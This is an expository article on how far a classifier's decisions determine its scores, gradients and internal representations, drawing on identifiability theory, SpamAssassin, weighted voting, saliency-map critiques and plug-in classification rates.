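# What a classifier's decisions reveal about its scores and internal features

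## Scores, thresholds and what it means to identify a feature

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers compute a real number from the input, the score, and compare it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. The resulting class is the decision. Users normally see only the decision, which carries much less information than the computation behind it, because many different scores lead to the same decisions and many different internal computations lead to the same scores. Mathematics can partly determine how far an observer can infer scores from decisions, and a neural network's internal computations from scores, but the rest requires experiments on trained networks.

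### A spam filter and its parts

As SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains, the open-source mail filter checks each message against a list of rules, each worth some number of points, and adds up the points of the matching rules to get a score. If the score reaches the threshold, the filter marks the message as spam. The default threshold is 5, which the SpamAssassin manual describes as "quite aggressive", recommending something like 8 or 10 for internet providers. A rule can also have negative points, so that a match lowers the score.

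The SpamAssassin documentation reproduces the header of one spam message that the filter missed. The message scored 1.3 against a threshold of 9.0, so the decision was "No". Six rules had matched. With the filter's Bayesian and network tests both switched on, three or more exclamation marks in the subject line added 0.650 points, an HTML-only message 0.320, three further rules about HTML and font colours 0.100 each, and a neutral Bayesian text test 0.001. The total is 1.271, which the header rounds to 1.3. The first remedy suggested in the documentation is to double the points for exclamation marks. This raises the message's score to about 1.92, and the decision is still "No". Someone who saw only which folder the message landed in could not tell that the rule had changed.

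Other filters compute a probability. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine learning course, describes one that gives one email a 0.99 probability of being spam and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95. So at the lower threshold, the filter makes the same decision about an email it rates as almost certainly spam and one it rates as only slightly more likely to be spam than not.

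These numbers are the model's estimates. The true probability that an input x belongs to class 1 (here, spam) is the conditional probability, written η(x), and a model's estimate may or may not come near it. It is often convenient to put probabilities on an unbounded scale, the log-odds, log(η/(1−η)). The filter in Google's example uses logistic regression, a method that computes a weighted sum z of measurements on the input and converts it into a probability by

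p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

which makes z the log-odds of p. On that scale the two emails stand at 4.60 and 0.04, and the thresholds 0.5 and 0.95 become 0 and 2.94. Either number can serve as the score. The decisions come out the same as long as the threshold moves to the new scale too.

When inputs vary continuously and the score s varies continuously with them, the decision boundary is the set of inputs x at which the decision changes, where s(x) equals the threshold t. The inputs that share any one score form a level set, so the decision boundary is one level set among many. On a relief map, the score would be the altitude, the level sets would be contour lines, and the decision boundary would be the coastline. A map that shows only the coastline separates land from sea correctly everywhere but doesn't show how high any mountain is.

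With more than two classes, a network usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and the decision is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Representation and head

A neural network computes its output in layers, and it is often useful to divide them into two parts. The first part, h, maps the input x to a vector of internal activations h(x), called the representation. The second part, c, called the head, maps the representation to an output. The predictor f = c ∘ h is the whole map from input to output, which applies h first and then c. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from the input and encodes in the representation, for instance along one direction of the vector.

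SpamAssassin fits the same scheme. Its h(x) is the list of rules that matched, and its c adds up their points. People wrote and named those rules, whereas training produces both h and c in a neural network, and the coordinates of h(x) come without labels. Researchers supply descriptions afterwards. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, lists some common in the literature: a representation is compressed, invariant to some change in the input, free of irrelevant information, or semantically meaningful. These descriptions are about h, but ordinary training and testing measure f, and more than one pair (h, c) can compose to the same f.

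Sevetlidis arranges this as a chain in which the pair (h, c) determines the predictor, and the predictor determines the risk, which is its average loss over the data. Each step discards information, so we can infer even less about the inside of a network from a single performance figure than from the full list of its decisions. For example, two spam filters can make the same number of each kind of mistake but misfile different messages.

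### Observationally equivalent, identifiable

Much of the vocabulary for such problems comes from economics, where researchers had to infer how a market worked from recorded prices and quantities. The textbook case is separating supply from demand. In his survey *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) credits Philip Wright with seeing the problem first. In 1915, Wright pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand.

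Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give a smaller example in *identification*, their entry for a dictionary of economics. Suppose that a quantity X follows a normal distribution whose mean is the difference of two unknown numbers, μ₁ − μ₂. Data on X can determine this difference and the variance of X, but not μ₁ and μ₂ separately. If the difference is 4, the pairs (5, 1) and (10, 6) both fit, as do infinitely many others, however much data anyone collects. If there is some outside reason to believe that μ₂ = 3μ₁, that assumption leaves only one pair, μ₁ = −2 and μ₂ = −6, without any new data.

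Dufour and Hsiao's definitions carry over to classifiers almost word for word. Let M be the set of models under consideration, and let O(m) stand for everything that an observer can see of a model m. Then:

- Two models m and m′ in M are observationally equivalent if O(m) = O(m′).
- A property is identifiable if any two observationally equivalent models in M agree on it.

Both definitions depend on O and M. A more detailed O can distinguish models that looked the same before, and a smaller M may exclude the alternative that prevented identification. A claim that a network feature is identifiable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the observer sees and which networks are being considered. Lewbel extends the second requirement to all identification, even in a pure experiment, because a model is always needed to connect the data with the quantity of interest.

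Identification also comes before estimation. In Lewbel's account, the observable side is what we would learn from unlimited data of the given kind. For a spam filter observed through its decisions, that is its decision on every possible email. If two filters make the same decision on every email, a larger test set won't help us tell them apart.

Under the usual definition, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always lead to different distributions of the data (Basse and Bojinov, 2020, *A general theory of identification*). Neural networks fail this test because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*). Definitions for networks therefore tend to be weaker. *Neural network identifiability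 for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), for example, counts a network as identifiable within a class if every network in that class with the same input-output map is equivalent to it, where "equivalent" allows for harmless changes like this relabelling. Someone interested in a single feature can use a still weaker definition, which lets the weights vary freely as long as the feature is present in every network consistent with the observations.

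### Four levels of observation

What an observer sees of a classifier can be put on a ladder with four rungs.

1. Decisions at one threshold. The observer knows into which folder each message goes.
2. The ranking of inputs. The observer knows which of any two messages has the higher score, without knowing the scores. Moving the threshold freely and recording the decisions gives the same knowledge, since some threshold separates any two messages with different scores.
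3. Exact probabilities. The observer reads the 0.99 or the 0.51 itself. Whether such numbers match the real frequency of spam, which is what it means for a predictor to be calibrated, is a further matter.
4. Internal activations. The observer sees h(x) as well as the output.

An observer on a higher rung who also knows the threshold has all the information available on the lower rungs. The SpamAssassin header covers most of the ladder in one line, which is far more than most classifiers give their users. The "No" is the decision, the 1.3 is the score (rounded to one decimal place, and not a probability), and the names of the matching rules are the representation.

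### Three voters

Weighted voting is a small classifier that anyone can check by hand. Each voter has a weight, and a motion passes if the total weight in favour reaches a quota. The input is the list of votes, the score is the total weight in favour, and the threshold is the quota. *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018) notes that weighted voting games are the same thing as linear threshold functions with no negative weights. A linear threshold function is a classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. SpamAssassin can be seen as a weighted vote among its rules, though some rules can have negative weight.

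Mason and Parsley (2011), in *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting*, compare two sets of weights for three voters, both with a quota of 0.51. In the first, two voters hold 0.49 each and the third holds 0.02. In the second, each voter holds a third. Multiplying all the weights and the quota by the same positive number doesn't change any outcome, so the first system is equivalent to weights of 49, 49 and 2 with a quota of 51. The second behaves exactly like weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a quota of 2. Three voters, A, B and C, can vote yes or no in only eight ways.

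| In favour | Total with weights 49, 49, 2 (quota 51) | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 (quota 2) | Decision in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | fails |
| A | 49 | 1 | fails |
| B | 49 | 1 | fails |
| C | 2 | 1 | fails |
| A and B | 98 | 2 | passes |
| A and C | 51 | 2 | passes |
| B and C | 51 | 2 | passes |
| A, B and C | 100 | 3 | passes |

In both systems, any two voters can carry a motion and no single voter can. C's vote settles the matter whenever A and B disagree, just as A's does whenever B and C disagree, so C has as much influence on the decisions as A, even though the first set of weights makes C look minor. Mason and Parsley conclude that weights can mislead and that the winning coalitions determine everything about such a game. The two systems are observationally equivalent to someone who sees only decisions at this quota. That person can identify C's influence on the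 outcome, but not C's share of the total weight.

The American Mathematical Society's *Voting Games* describes a county council on which five cities have 7, 4, 3, 3 and 1 votes, roughly in line with their populations, and a motion needs 10 votes to pass. It passes only if the first city and at least one of the next three support it, or if those three all do, so the cities with 4 and 3 votes have equal influence. The fifth city, which has 10,000 inhabitants, adds 1 to the score whenever its representative votes in favour, but it never changes a decision. Finding a component with a nonzero weight inside a classifier therefore doesn't prove that any decision depends on it.

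The second rung of the ladder is enough to tell the two three-voter systems apart. With weights 49, 49 and 2, a motion that A and B support has a higher score than one that A and C support; with equal weights, the two motions tie. Both systems make the same decisions when the quota is 51 per cent of the total weight, but not when it rises to 52 per cent. In the first system, C can then no longer carry a motion with either A or B, so it loses all influence. With equal weights, any two voters hold two thirds of the total and can still carry a motion.

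Someone who tries to work out what a network has learned from its answers alone is like an outsider who sees the council's results but not its rules. If two networks give the same answer to every input, their internal differences hardly matter to a user who never changes anything, but they can matter to engineers who do. Engineers move thresholds when the consequences of errors change. They also keep a representation h and train a new head on it for another task, which may need information that the old head ignored. Roeder, Metz and Kingma add that identifiable representations would make results easier to reproduce and reduce wasted retraining.

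This problem is easily confused with underspecification, in which one training procedure can return several predictors that do about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on new kinds of data. Those predictors give different answers on some inputs, and a good enough test would find those inputs. Sevetlidis asks what is still undetermined about the representation once the predictor is fixed, and no test of the predictor's answers can help with that.

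## Theory: which scores share one decision boundary

Subtracting the threshold from the score makes it easier to work out which scores fit a given set of decisions. The classifier then reports class 1 where the resulting score is positive and class 0 where it is negative, and the decision boundary lies where it is 0.

### Multiplying by a positive function

Let s and s′ be two scores with threshold 0 (the prime marks a second score, not a derivative). They give the same decisions exactly when their signs agree at every input. Away from the boundary neither score is 0, so we can divide one by the other and call the ratio k(x). Two numbers with the same sign have a positive ratio, so

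s′(x) = k(x)·s(x), with k(x) > 0.

The converse also holds, because multiplying s by any positive function k preserves its sign at every input. Since k can be 1,000 at one input and 0.001 at the next, we cannot infer the score's magnitude anywhere off the boundary from decisions at a single threshold.

They do carry some information about how the score changes at the boundary. The gradient ∇s is the vector of partial derivatives of s, and it points in the direction in which s rises fastest. Suppose that s, s′ and k are smooth and that both scores have nonzero gradients on the boundary. By the product rule,

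∇s′ = k∇s + s∇k.

On the boundary, s = 0, so the second term disappears and ∇s′ = k∇s. The two gradients point the same way there, though their lengths may differ. Geometrically, the boundary is a level set of both scores, so both gradients are perpendicular to it, and both point toward the side where both scores are positive.

Off the boundary, s is not 0, so the term s∇k can contribute to ∇s′. Since k can slope in any direction, ∇s′ can too. Someone who probes a classifier's decisions near the boundary can learn which way the boundary faces, but can't learn anything about the gradient at an input far from it.

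### Transformations that keep the ranking

An observer who can also move the threshold learns how the score ranks the inputs, and far fewer scores match that ranking than match the decisions at a single threshold. If φ is a strictly increasing function with φ(0) = 0, the score s′ = φ(s) gives the same decisions as s and ranks inputs in the same order. Inputs that tie under s still tie under s′, so the two scores have the same level sets, and only the values on them can change. Converting log-odds to probability also preserves the decisions and the ranking, provided the threshold moves from 0 to 1/2.

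Only increasing functions of s keep its ranking. If s and s′ order all inputs alike, ties included, then for each value u that s takes, we can define φ(u) as the value of s′ at any input where s equals u. The choice of input doesn't matter, because inputs that tie under s also tie under s′. φ is increasing because the orders agree.

When s′ = φ(s) for an increasing function φ, the chain rule gives ∇s′ = φ′(s)∇s, so the gradients are parallel wherever φ′(s) is positive, not just on the boundary. The ratio k is then φ(s)/s, which depends on x only through the score. Some ratios that depend only on the score still don't give an increasing transformation. For example, k = 1/(1 + s²) turns s into s/(1 + s²), which has the same sign as s but falls once s passes 1, so an input with s = 3 gets 0.3 and ranks below an input with s = 1, which gets 0.5.

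### Three scores for one ellipse

Consider points (x₁, x₂) in the plane, with class 1 outside the ellipse x₁² + 2x₂² = 1 and class 0 inside it. One score that separates the classes is g = x₁² + 2x₂² − 1. Two others are log(g + 1), an increasing function of g, and g·(1 + x₁²), which multiplies g by a positive function of the position. All three are 0 on the ellipse, positive outside it and negative inside it, with the logarithm tending to minus infinity at the centre.

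| Score | Value at (0, 2) | Value at (2, 0) | Gradient direction at (0.58, 0.58), on the ellipse | Gradient direction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 7 | 3 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| log(g + 1) | 2.08 | 1.39 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| g·(1 + x₁²) | 7 | 15 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

The gradient of g is (2x₁, 4x₂), which is (2, 4) at the point (1, 1). The gradient of log(g + 1) is this vector divided by g + 1 = 3, so its length changes but its direction doesn't. For the third score, the product rule gives 2·(2, 4) + 2·(2, 0) = (8, 8), where the second term is g times the gradient of 1 + x₁². On the ellipse, g = 0, so that term is 0 and all three gradients point in the same direction.

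The level sets show the same split. The level set of g through (1, 1) is a larger ellipse that crosses the axes at x₁ = 1.73 and x₂ = 1.22, so it is wider than it is tall. The third score's level set through the same point crosses them at 1.50 and 1.58, so it is slightly taller than it is wide. Someone who knows only the decisions at threshold 0 cannot tell which of these shapes the score's level set has.

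This difference changes which points are in class 1 once the threshold moves. A threshold of 5 on g keeps (0, 2) in class 1 and removes (2, 0), while a threshold of 10 on the third score keeps (2, 0) and removes (0, 2).

### Testing Wetzel's equivalence class

If increasing transformations keep gradient directions, comparing those directions might show whether two scores are transformations of each other. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) builds a method on this idea. Wetzel assumes that a trained classifier's score may have the form f = φ(g), where g is a short formula that determines the decisions and φ is a complicated transformation that obscures g. He defines two scores as encoding the same concept if one is an invertible and continuously differentiable function of the other.

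Nobody knows φ in advance, and checking whether one exists takes a lot of computation. Wetzel therefore defines a second class, which contains every score whose gradient points in the same direction as that of g wherever the gradient of g is nonzero, and is 0 everywhere else. Because gradients are easy to compute, a genetic algorithm can mutate and recombine candidate formulas to search for one whose gradient directions match the network's. Wetzel demonstrates such searches on trained classifiers.

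In the ellipse example (excluding the centre, where the logarithm is undefined), this class contains g and log(g + 1) but not g·(1 + x₁²). The result of such a search therefore depends on the score the network computes, so another network with the same boundary could yield a different formula.

Wetzel claims to prove that the two classes are equal whenever the set of inputs is compact (closed and bounded) and simply connected (in one piece, without holes). As stated, the result is wrong in both directions.

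To prove one direction, it is enough to assume that f = φ(g) and that φ has a positive slope everywhere, because the gradients of f and g then point the same way. Wetzel assumes only that φ is invertible and argues that its slope is therefore never 0, but u³ is invertible and has slope 0 at u = 0. With g = x and f = x³, the gradient of g at x = 0 is 1 and that of f is 0, so f fails the gradient test even though it is an invertible function of g. A decreasing φ, such as −u, also fails, because it reverses every gradient. Requiring a positive slope rules out little of use for classifiers, since a decreasing φ would swap the two classes anyway.

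The other direction has a deeper problem. Parallel gradients mean that ∇f = λ(x)∇g for some positive factor λ(x). The proof sets λ(x) equal to φ′(g(x)), the slope of φ at g(x), and integrates this slope to build φ. This assumes that λ is the same at any two inputs where g is equal, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

There is a counterexample on the interval from −1 to 1, which is compact and simply connected. Let g(x) = x², and let f(x) be x² to the left of 0 and 2x² to the right. Both functions are continuously differentiable, fall on the left, rise on the right, and have slope 0 at 0, so they pass the gradient test everywhere. But g is 0.25 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, while f is 0.25 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. No function φ can send 0.25 to two different values, so f is not a function of g. g is not a function of f either, because f is 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1/√2,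 while g is 1 at the first point and 0.5 at the second.

The proof fails on this example. Its central formula equates the change in φ(g) from the start of a path to its end with the change in f. From −0.5 to 0.5, the change in φ(g) is 0 because g has the same value at both ends, but f changes by 0.25.

Scores that pass the test may not share a decision boundary. With g and a threshold of 0.25, class 1 consists of the inputs more than 0.5 from 0 on either side. Any threshold on f puts the boundary closer to 0 on the right than on the left, so no threshold on f reproduces those decisions.

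The proof requires every level set of g to be in one piece. Suppose this holds, the inputs fill an open, connected region, and neither gradient is ever 0. Moving along a level set of g means moving at right angles to ∇g, and hence to ∇f, so f doesn't change either. Because the level set is in one piece, we can reach all of it this way, so f has a single value there. That makes f a function of g, and the function is increasing because both scores rise in the same direction. In the counterexample, each level set of x² above 0 consists of two separate points, so we can't move from one to the other along the level set.

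The gap also appears in two dimensions. On a relief map with two mountains joined by a pass, a contour line just above the pass consists of two loops. If we smoothly stretch the lower mountain upwards from the height of the pass, every loop keeps its shape and every slope keeps its compass direction, but the lower peak can become the higher one. Requiring the map to be simply connected doesn't close the gap, because that rules out holes in the map but doesn't limit how many pieces a contour line has.

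Wetzel acknowledges that real data may violate his assumptions, but expects the two classes to still agree approximately. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, extend the method to hidden neurons and reuse the gradient class without a new proof. They state that every function in the gradient class is an invertible transformation of g, but the counterexample refutes this half of the claim that the two classes are equal.

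This could happen in one of their test systems, a particle with energy ½v² + sin(x), where x is position and v is velocity. At low energies the particle stays in one valley of the sine curve, so a level set of the energy has a separate loop for each valley. If the data cover several valleys, a neuron could stretch the energy differently in each and still pass the test. The search returned the correct energy up to a constant factor, but matching gradients can't show that the neuron used the same scale in every valley.

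### What different scores cost a network

Decisions do not determine the function k, but some choices of k require much larger network weights than others. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the standard measure of this is a function's Radon total variation. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) explains that, up to constant factors, this quantity is the smallest sum of squared weights with which such networks can approximate the function. Weight decay, a common training penalty, penalizes the same sum, so it pushes training toward scores that need smaller weights among those that fit the labels.

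For a function of one variable that is flat at both ends, the cost is the total amount by which its slope changes. If a ramp climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance ε, its slope rises from 0 to 1/ε and falls back to 0, so the total is 2/ε. Two ramps with the same midpoint give the same decisions at a threshold of one half, but the total is 2 for a ramp of width 1 and 200 for a ramp of width 0.01. For a vertical step, it would be infinite.

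In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) extends this comparison to higher dimensions. His target region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, the sort of region a decision tree marks out by testing one variable at a time. The most direct score is the indicator, which is 1 in the box and 0 elsewhere, and its cost is infinite in every dimension. If we replace each of the tree's yes-or-no tests with a ramp, the cost generally remains infinite in two or more dimensions. With sigmoid curves, it is infinite whenever the tree has two or more tests. Blurring the whole indicator with a Gaussian makes the cost finite, though Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the dimension.

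He then constructs a smooth score that equals 1 throughout the box and falls off outside it at a rate set by a sharpness parameter λ. If inputs with a score of at least 1 count as class 1, this score gives the same decision as the indicator on every input. A shallow network with bounded weights can represent the smooth score for any fixed λ, but not the indicator. Raising λ brings the smooth score closer to the indicator. The average difference between the two shrinks at a rate that depends on how much data lie near the surface of the box, while in d dimensions the bound on the size of the weights needed grows like λ to the power d.

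The gradient rule derived above doesn't apply to this example. The smooth score equals 1 on the whole box, so its gradient on the boundary is 0, and the level set at 1 is the entire box rather than its surface. Any smooth score with the box's surface in a level set must have zero gradient at the corners, because a level set can't have a corner where the gradient is nonzero. But the flatness also makes the exact match sensitive to small errors. A network that approximates the score to within 0.001 might output 0.999 inside the box and reject inputs that belong there. Lowering the threshold slightly fixes this but makes the accepted region slightly larger and rounds its corners.

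### Several classes and the softmax

With several classes, the observer cannot determine the logits even from exact probabilities. Let zᵢ(x) be the logit of class i and pᵢ the probability that softmax assigns to that class. If we add the same amount q(x) to every logit, where q can be any function of the input, each exponential in the softmax is multiplied by e^(q(x)), which cancels when we divide by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10.

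If two networks give equal probabilities, their logits can differ only by the same amount added to every logit, because zᵢ − zⱼ equals log(pᵢ/pⱼ) and so the probabilities determine every difference between logits. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) points out that with two classes, softmax is the logistic function applied to the difference of the two logits. That difference is the score of a binary classifier.

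Decisions alone determine much less. On the boundary between classes i and j, the difference zᵢ − zⱼ takes the role of s from earlier. If networks make the same decisions, the gradients of this difference must point in the same direction at boundary points where they are nonzero, but they can point in different directions elsewhere.

### Saliency maps

The common shift can affect saliency maps, a popular way of explaining image classifiers. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly the network's output depends on it, and many methods measure this by the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding q(x) to all logits adds ∇q to each of these gradients. The probabilities, the training loss and the gradient of the loss remain unchanged.

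Suppose a classifier has two input pixels, a and b, and its logits are 3a for "cat" and a for "dog". The probability of "cat" depends only on their difference, 2a, and so not on b. Adding 100b to both logits changes the gradient of the cat logit from (3, 0) to (3, 100). The gradient map then highlights pixel b, although changing b still doesn't affect either probability. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" as evidence about how the network tells classes apart.

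Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation for why the maps from ordinary networks often look sensible. They interpret e^(zᵢ(x)), up to a constant, as the network's implicit estimate of how common the pair of image x and label i is. Under this interpretation, a logit-gradient describes what images of class i look like, and adding q(x) changes how common each image is without changing how probable each class is for a given image. Maps would then look sensible to the extent that this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

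They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer network. The first had ordinary training. The second had an extra objective called score matching, which pulls the implicit model towards the data (here "score" means the gradient of a log-density, not a classifier's score). The third had an objective that pushes the implicit model away from the data, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then deleted the pixels that each map rated least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the second and fourth networks did best, and those from the third did worst. This held even when they used all four sets of maps to explain the ordinary network, so its own gradients explained it less well than those of the second or fourth network.

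The result fits the hypothesis, but smoothness might also explain it. The gradient penalty isn't designed to model images, yet an independent classifier recognised 80.07 per cent of the images generated by the penalised network, compared with 72.75 per cent of those from the score-matched one. Score matching also lowered accuracy from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent, and Srinivas and Fleuret say they can't explain why ordinary training would align the implicit model with the data. They advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit-gradients, or to use them only on networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

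Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) revise Srinivas's earlier explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They define a classifier by its probabilities, which removes the common shift from the start. According to them, gradients look sensible because the network is less sensitive to noise that takes an image away from the set of natural images than to noise in general. They also argue that the relevant distribution is that of the discriminative parts of an image, such as the bird in a photograph, rather than the whole image, because an optimal classifier doesn't need to model the background.

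A more practical reply comes from Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, who compare gradients of logits with gradients of probabilities. For an input variable x,

∂p_c/∂x = p_c·(∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x).

The bracket subtracts the probability-weighted average of all the logit-gradients, so a shift common to all the logits drops out. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for this reason. But they note that when the network is nearly certain, the gradient of the probability shrinks towards 0, and methods that use one gradient at one input may do better with logits. Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients at a late layer, is one such method. They also tried the logarithm of the probability and mostly saw little difference. This is expected for a single gradient, because taking the logarithm only divides the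 gradient by p_c.

The gradient of a difference between two logits avoids both problems, because the shift cancels and no factor of p_c shrinks it. Grad-CAM on probabilities already uses such differences in a weighted form. According to a theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), its heatmap for class c, before the step that discards negative values, is

E_c(probability) = p_c · Σ_k p_k·(E_c − E_k),

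where k runs over the other classes and E_c and E_k are the heatmaps from single logits. A region that raises the logits of "boxer" and "cat" alike therefore drops out of the comparison between them.

It is less clear which choice gives better maps in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities, and that methods that add up gradients along a path did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas had suggested the opposite for both types. The shift argument shows only that a logit-gradient may contain a component unrelated to the probabilities. The size of that component in a given trained network has to be measured.

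Removing the shift does not make gradients trustworthy either. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid wave, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 100. Two networks with almost identical losses can therefore have very different loss-gradients, although networks with exactly equal probabilities cannot.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found failures in trained networks that the shift can't explain. They made each image from two blocks, placed at random at the top or bottom. One block held a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other held a fixed pattern that carried no information. Gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while gradients of networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image highlighted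 only the digit. Shah and colleagues trace the error to other images in the data set that have the digit where the given image has the fixed pattern. They report that their results also hold for gradients of the loss, which a common shift of the logits can't change.

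## Theory: why classifying needs less than estimating probabilities

A classifier can make the best possible decisions even if all of its probability estimates are far off. It only has to put each input on the correct side of the threshold, and many scores do this equally well. The loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to minimise, largely determines which of these scores training produces.

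### The best possible classifier

Suppose half of all emails contain a link, and a filter's only input is whether an email has one. The conditional probability η that an email is spam is 0.6 for emails without a link and 0.9 for emails with one.

At any input x, reporting class 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and reporting class 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The best classifier therefore reports class 1 whenever η(x) is above 1/2. In the example, it marks every email as spam. It misclassifies 40 per cent of the emails without links and 10 per cent of those with links, or 25 per cent overall, and no filter that uses only links can do better.

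A classifier that picks the other class at x raises the chance of an error there by the difference between η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over the inputs gives the excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the best possible one:

excess error = E[|2η(x) − 1| · 1(wrong side)].

E is the average over inputs, and 1(wrong side) is 1 where the decision differs from the best classifier's and 0 elsewhere. A filter that lets through all emails without links has an excess error of 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, so it is wrong 35 per cent of the time.

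Now suppose that the filter computes an estimate η̂(x) of the probability and compares it with 1/2. If this puts x on the wrong side, 1/2 lies between the estimate and the truth, so |η − 1/2| can't be larger than |η̂ − η|. Doubling both and averaging gives

excess error ≤ 2E|η̂ − η|.

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) contains both formulas. A plug-in classifier estimates η and then applies the threshold 1/2 to the estimate. If the estimates are accurate on average, the decisions must be close to the best possible.

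The converse is false, as three scores for the email example show. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the filter assigns to each email's true class, averaged over emails.

| Score | Without a link (η = 0.6) | With a link (η = 0.9) | Average error in the probabilities | Wrong decisions at threshold 1/2 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
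| B | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 25% | 1.26 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.56 |

All three scores lead to the best possible decisions, although B's probabilities are off by 0.39 in each group. A filter that gave 0.49 and 0.9 would be off by only 0.055 on average, but it would let through all emails without links. Its excess error would be 0.1, close to the bound of 0.11. For B, the bound is 0.78 and the excess error is 0.

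The three scores stop being interchangeable once the two kinds of error carry different penalties. If marking a legitimate email as spam has penalty t and missing a spam email has penalty 1 − t, then marking an email has an average penalty of t(1 − η) and letting it through has an average penalty of (1 − t)η. Marking therefore has the lower average penalty exactly when η is above t. At t = 0.7, A marks only the emails with links, B marks only those without, and C marks everything. Their average penalties per email are 0.125, 0.275 and 0.175, so only A's decisions are still the best possible.

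### When classification is fast

The bound 2E|η̂ − η| includes every error in the estimated probabilities, but only errors that move the estimate across 1/2 affect the decisions. When η is far from 1/2, only a large error can do this, and when η is close to 1/2, a wrong decision raises the probability of misclassification only slightly. The difficulty of classification therefore depends on how many inputs have η close to 1/2.

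Audibert and Tsybakov express this through a margin condition, which says that for every t > 0, the fraction of inputs with 0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C₀t^α, for some constants C₀ and α. With α = 0 this rules out nothing, and a larger α means fewer borderline inputs. If no estimate is off by more than ε, a wrong decision can only happen where η is within ε of 1/2. At most a fraction C₀ε^α of inputs are that close without being exactly at 1/2, where either decision is equally good. Each wrong decision adds at most 2ε to the chance of error, so

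excess error ≤ 2C₀ε^(1+α).

With α = 1, cutting the largest error in the probabilities to a tenth cuts this bound to a hundredth.

The same effect changes how much data a classifier needs. Suppose η depends on d variables and has smoothness m, roughly meaning that it has m bounded derivatives. As the number n of training examples grows, the standard guarantee for the average error of the probability estimates shrinks like n^(−m/(2m+d)). Audibert and Tsybakov prove that the excess error can shrink like n^(−m(1+α)/(2m+d)) if the density of the inputs stays between two positive bounds over the region they occupy.

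With two input variables, m = 2 and α = 1, the guaranteed error in the probabilities shrinks as n^(−1/3) and the guaranteed excess error as n^(−2/3). Reducing the error in the probabilities to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as much data, while reducing the excess error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much. If the density of the inputs may fall to 0 in places, the best guarantee for the excess error weakens to n^(−1/2).

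The most favourable case is when η takes no values in some interval around 1/2. Audibert and Tsybakov show that the excess error can then fall exponentially in n. The email example meets this condition, since η always differs from 1/2 by at least 0.1. Suppose a filter estimates the spam rate of emails without links by counting. With 100 such labelled emails, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05, and the chance that fewer than half of them are spam is about 1.7 per cent. With 400, the typical error only halves, but the chance of a non-spam majority falls to about 0.002 per cent.

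Audibert and Tsybakov show that classifiers can estimate probabilities and still reach the fast rates. They construct plug-in classifiers that do so, disproving a conjecture that plug-in classifiers generally learn more slowly than methods that choose a boundary by minimising the number of training errors. The earlier comparison made assumptions about the smoothness of η for plug-in classifiers but about the simplicity of the boundary for the other methods, so the rates weren't directly comparable. Some plug-in classifiers learn faster than the rate 1/n, though in this setting that can't happen if η crosses 1/2 in the interior of the region that the inputs occupy.

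### Calibrated but uninformative

Score C is calibrated, because it gives every email 0.75 and 75 per cent of all emails are spam. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, define a calibrated predictor by the condition

P(y = 1 | η̂(x) = u) = u

for every value u that η̂ takes. The left side is the frequency of class 1 among all inputs that receive the value u, not the probability at one particular input. A calibrated predictor therefore has to match only the average of η over each of its level sets. It equals η only if η is also constant on each of those sets.

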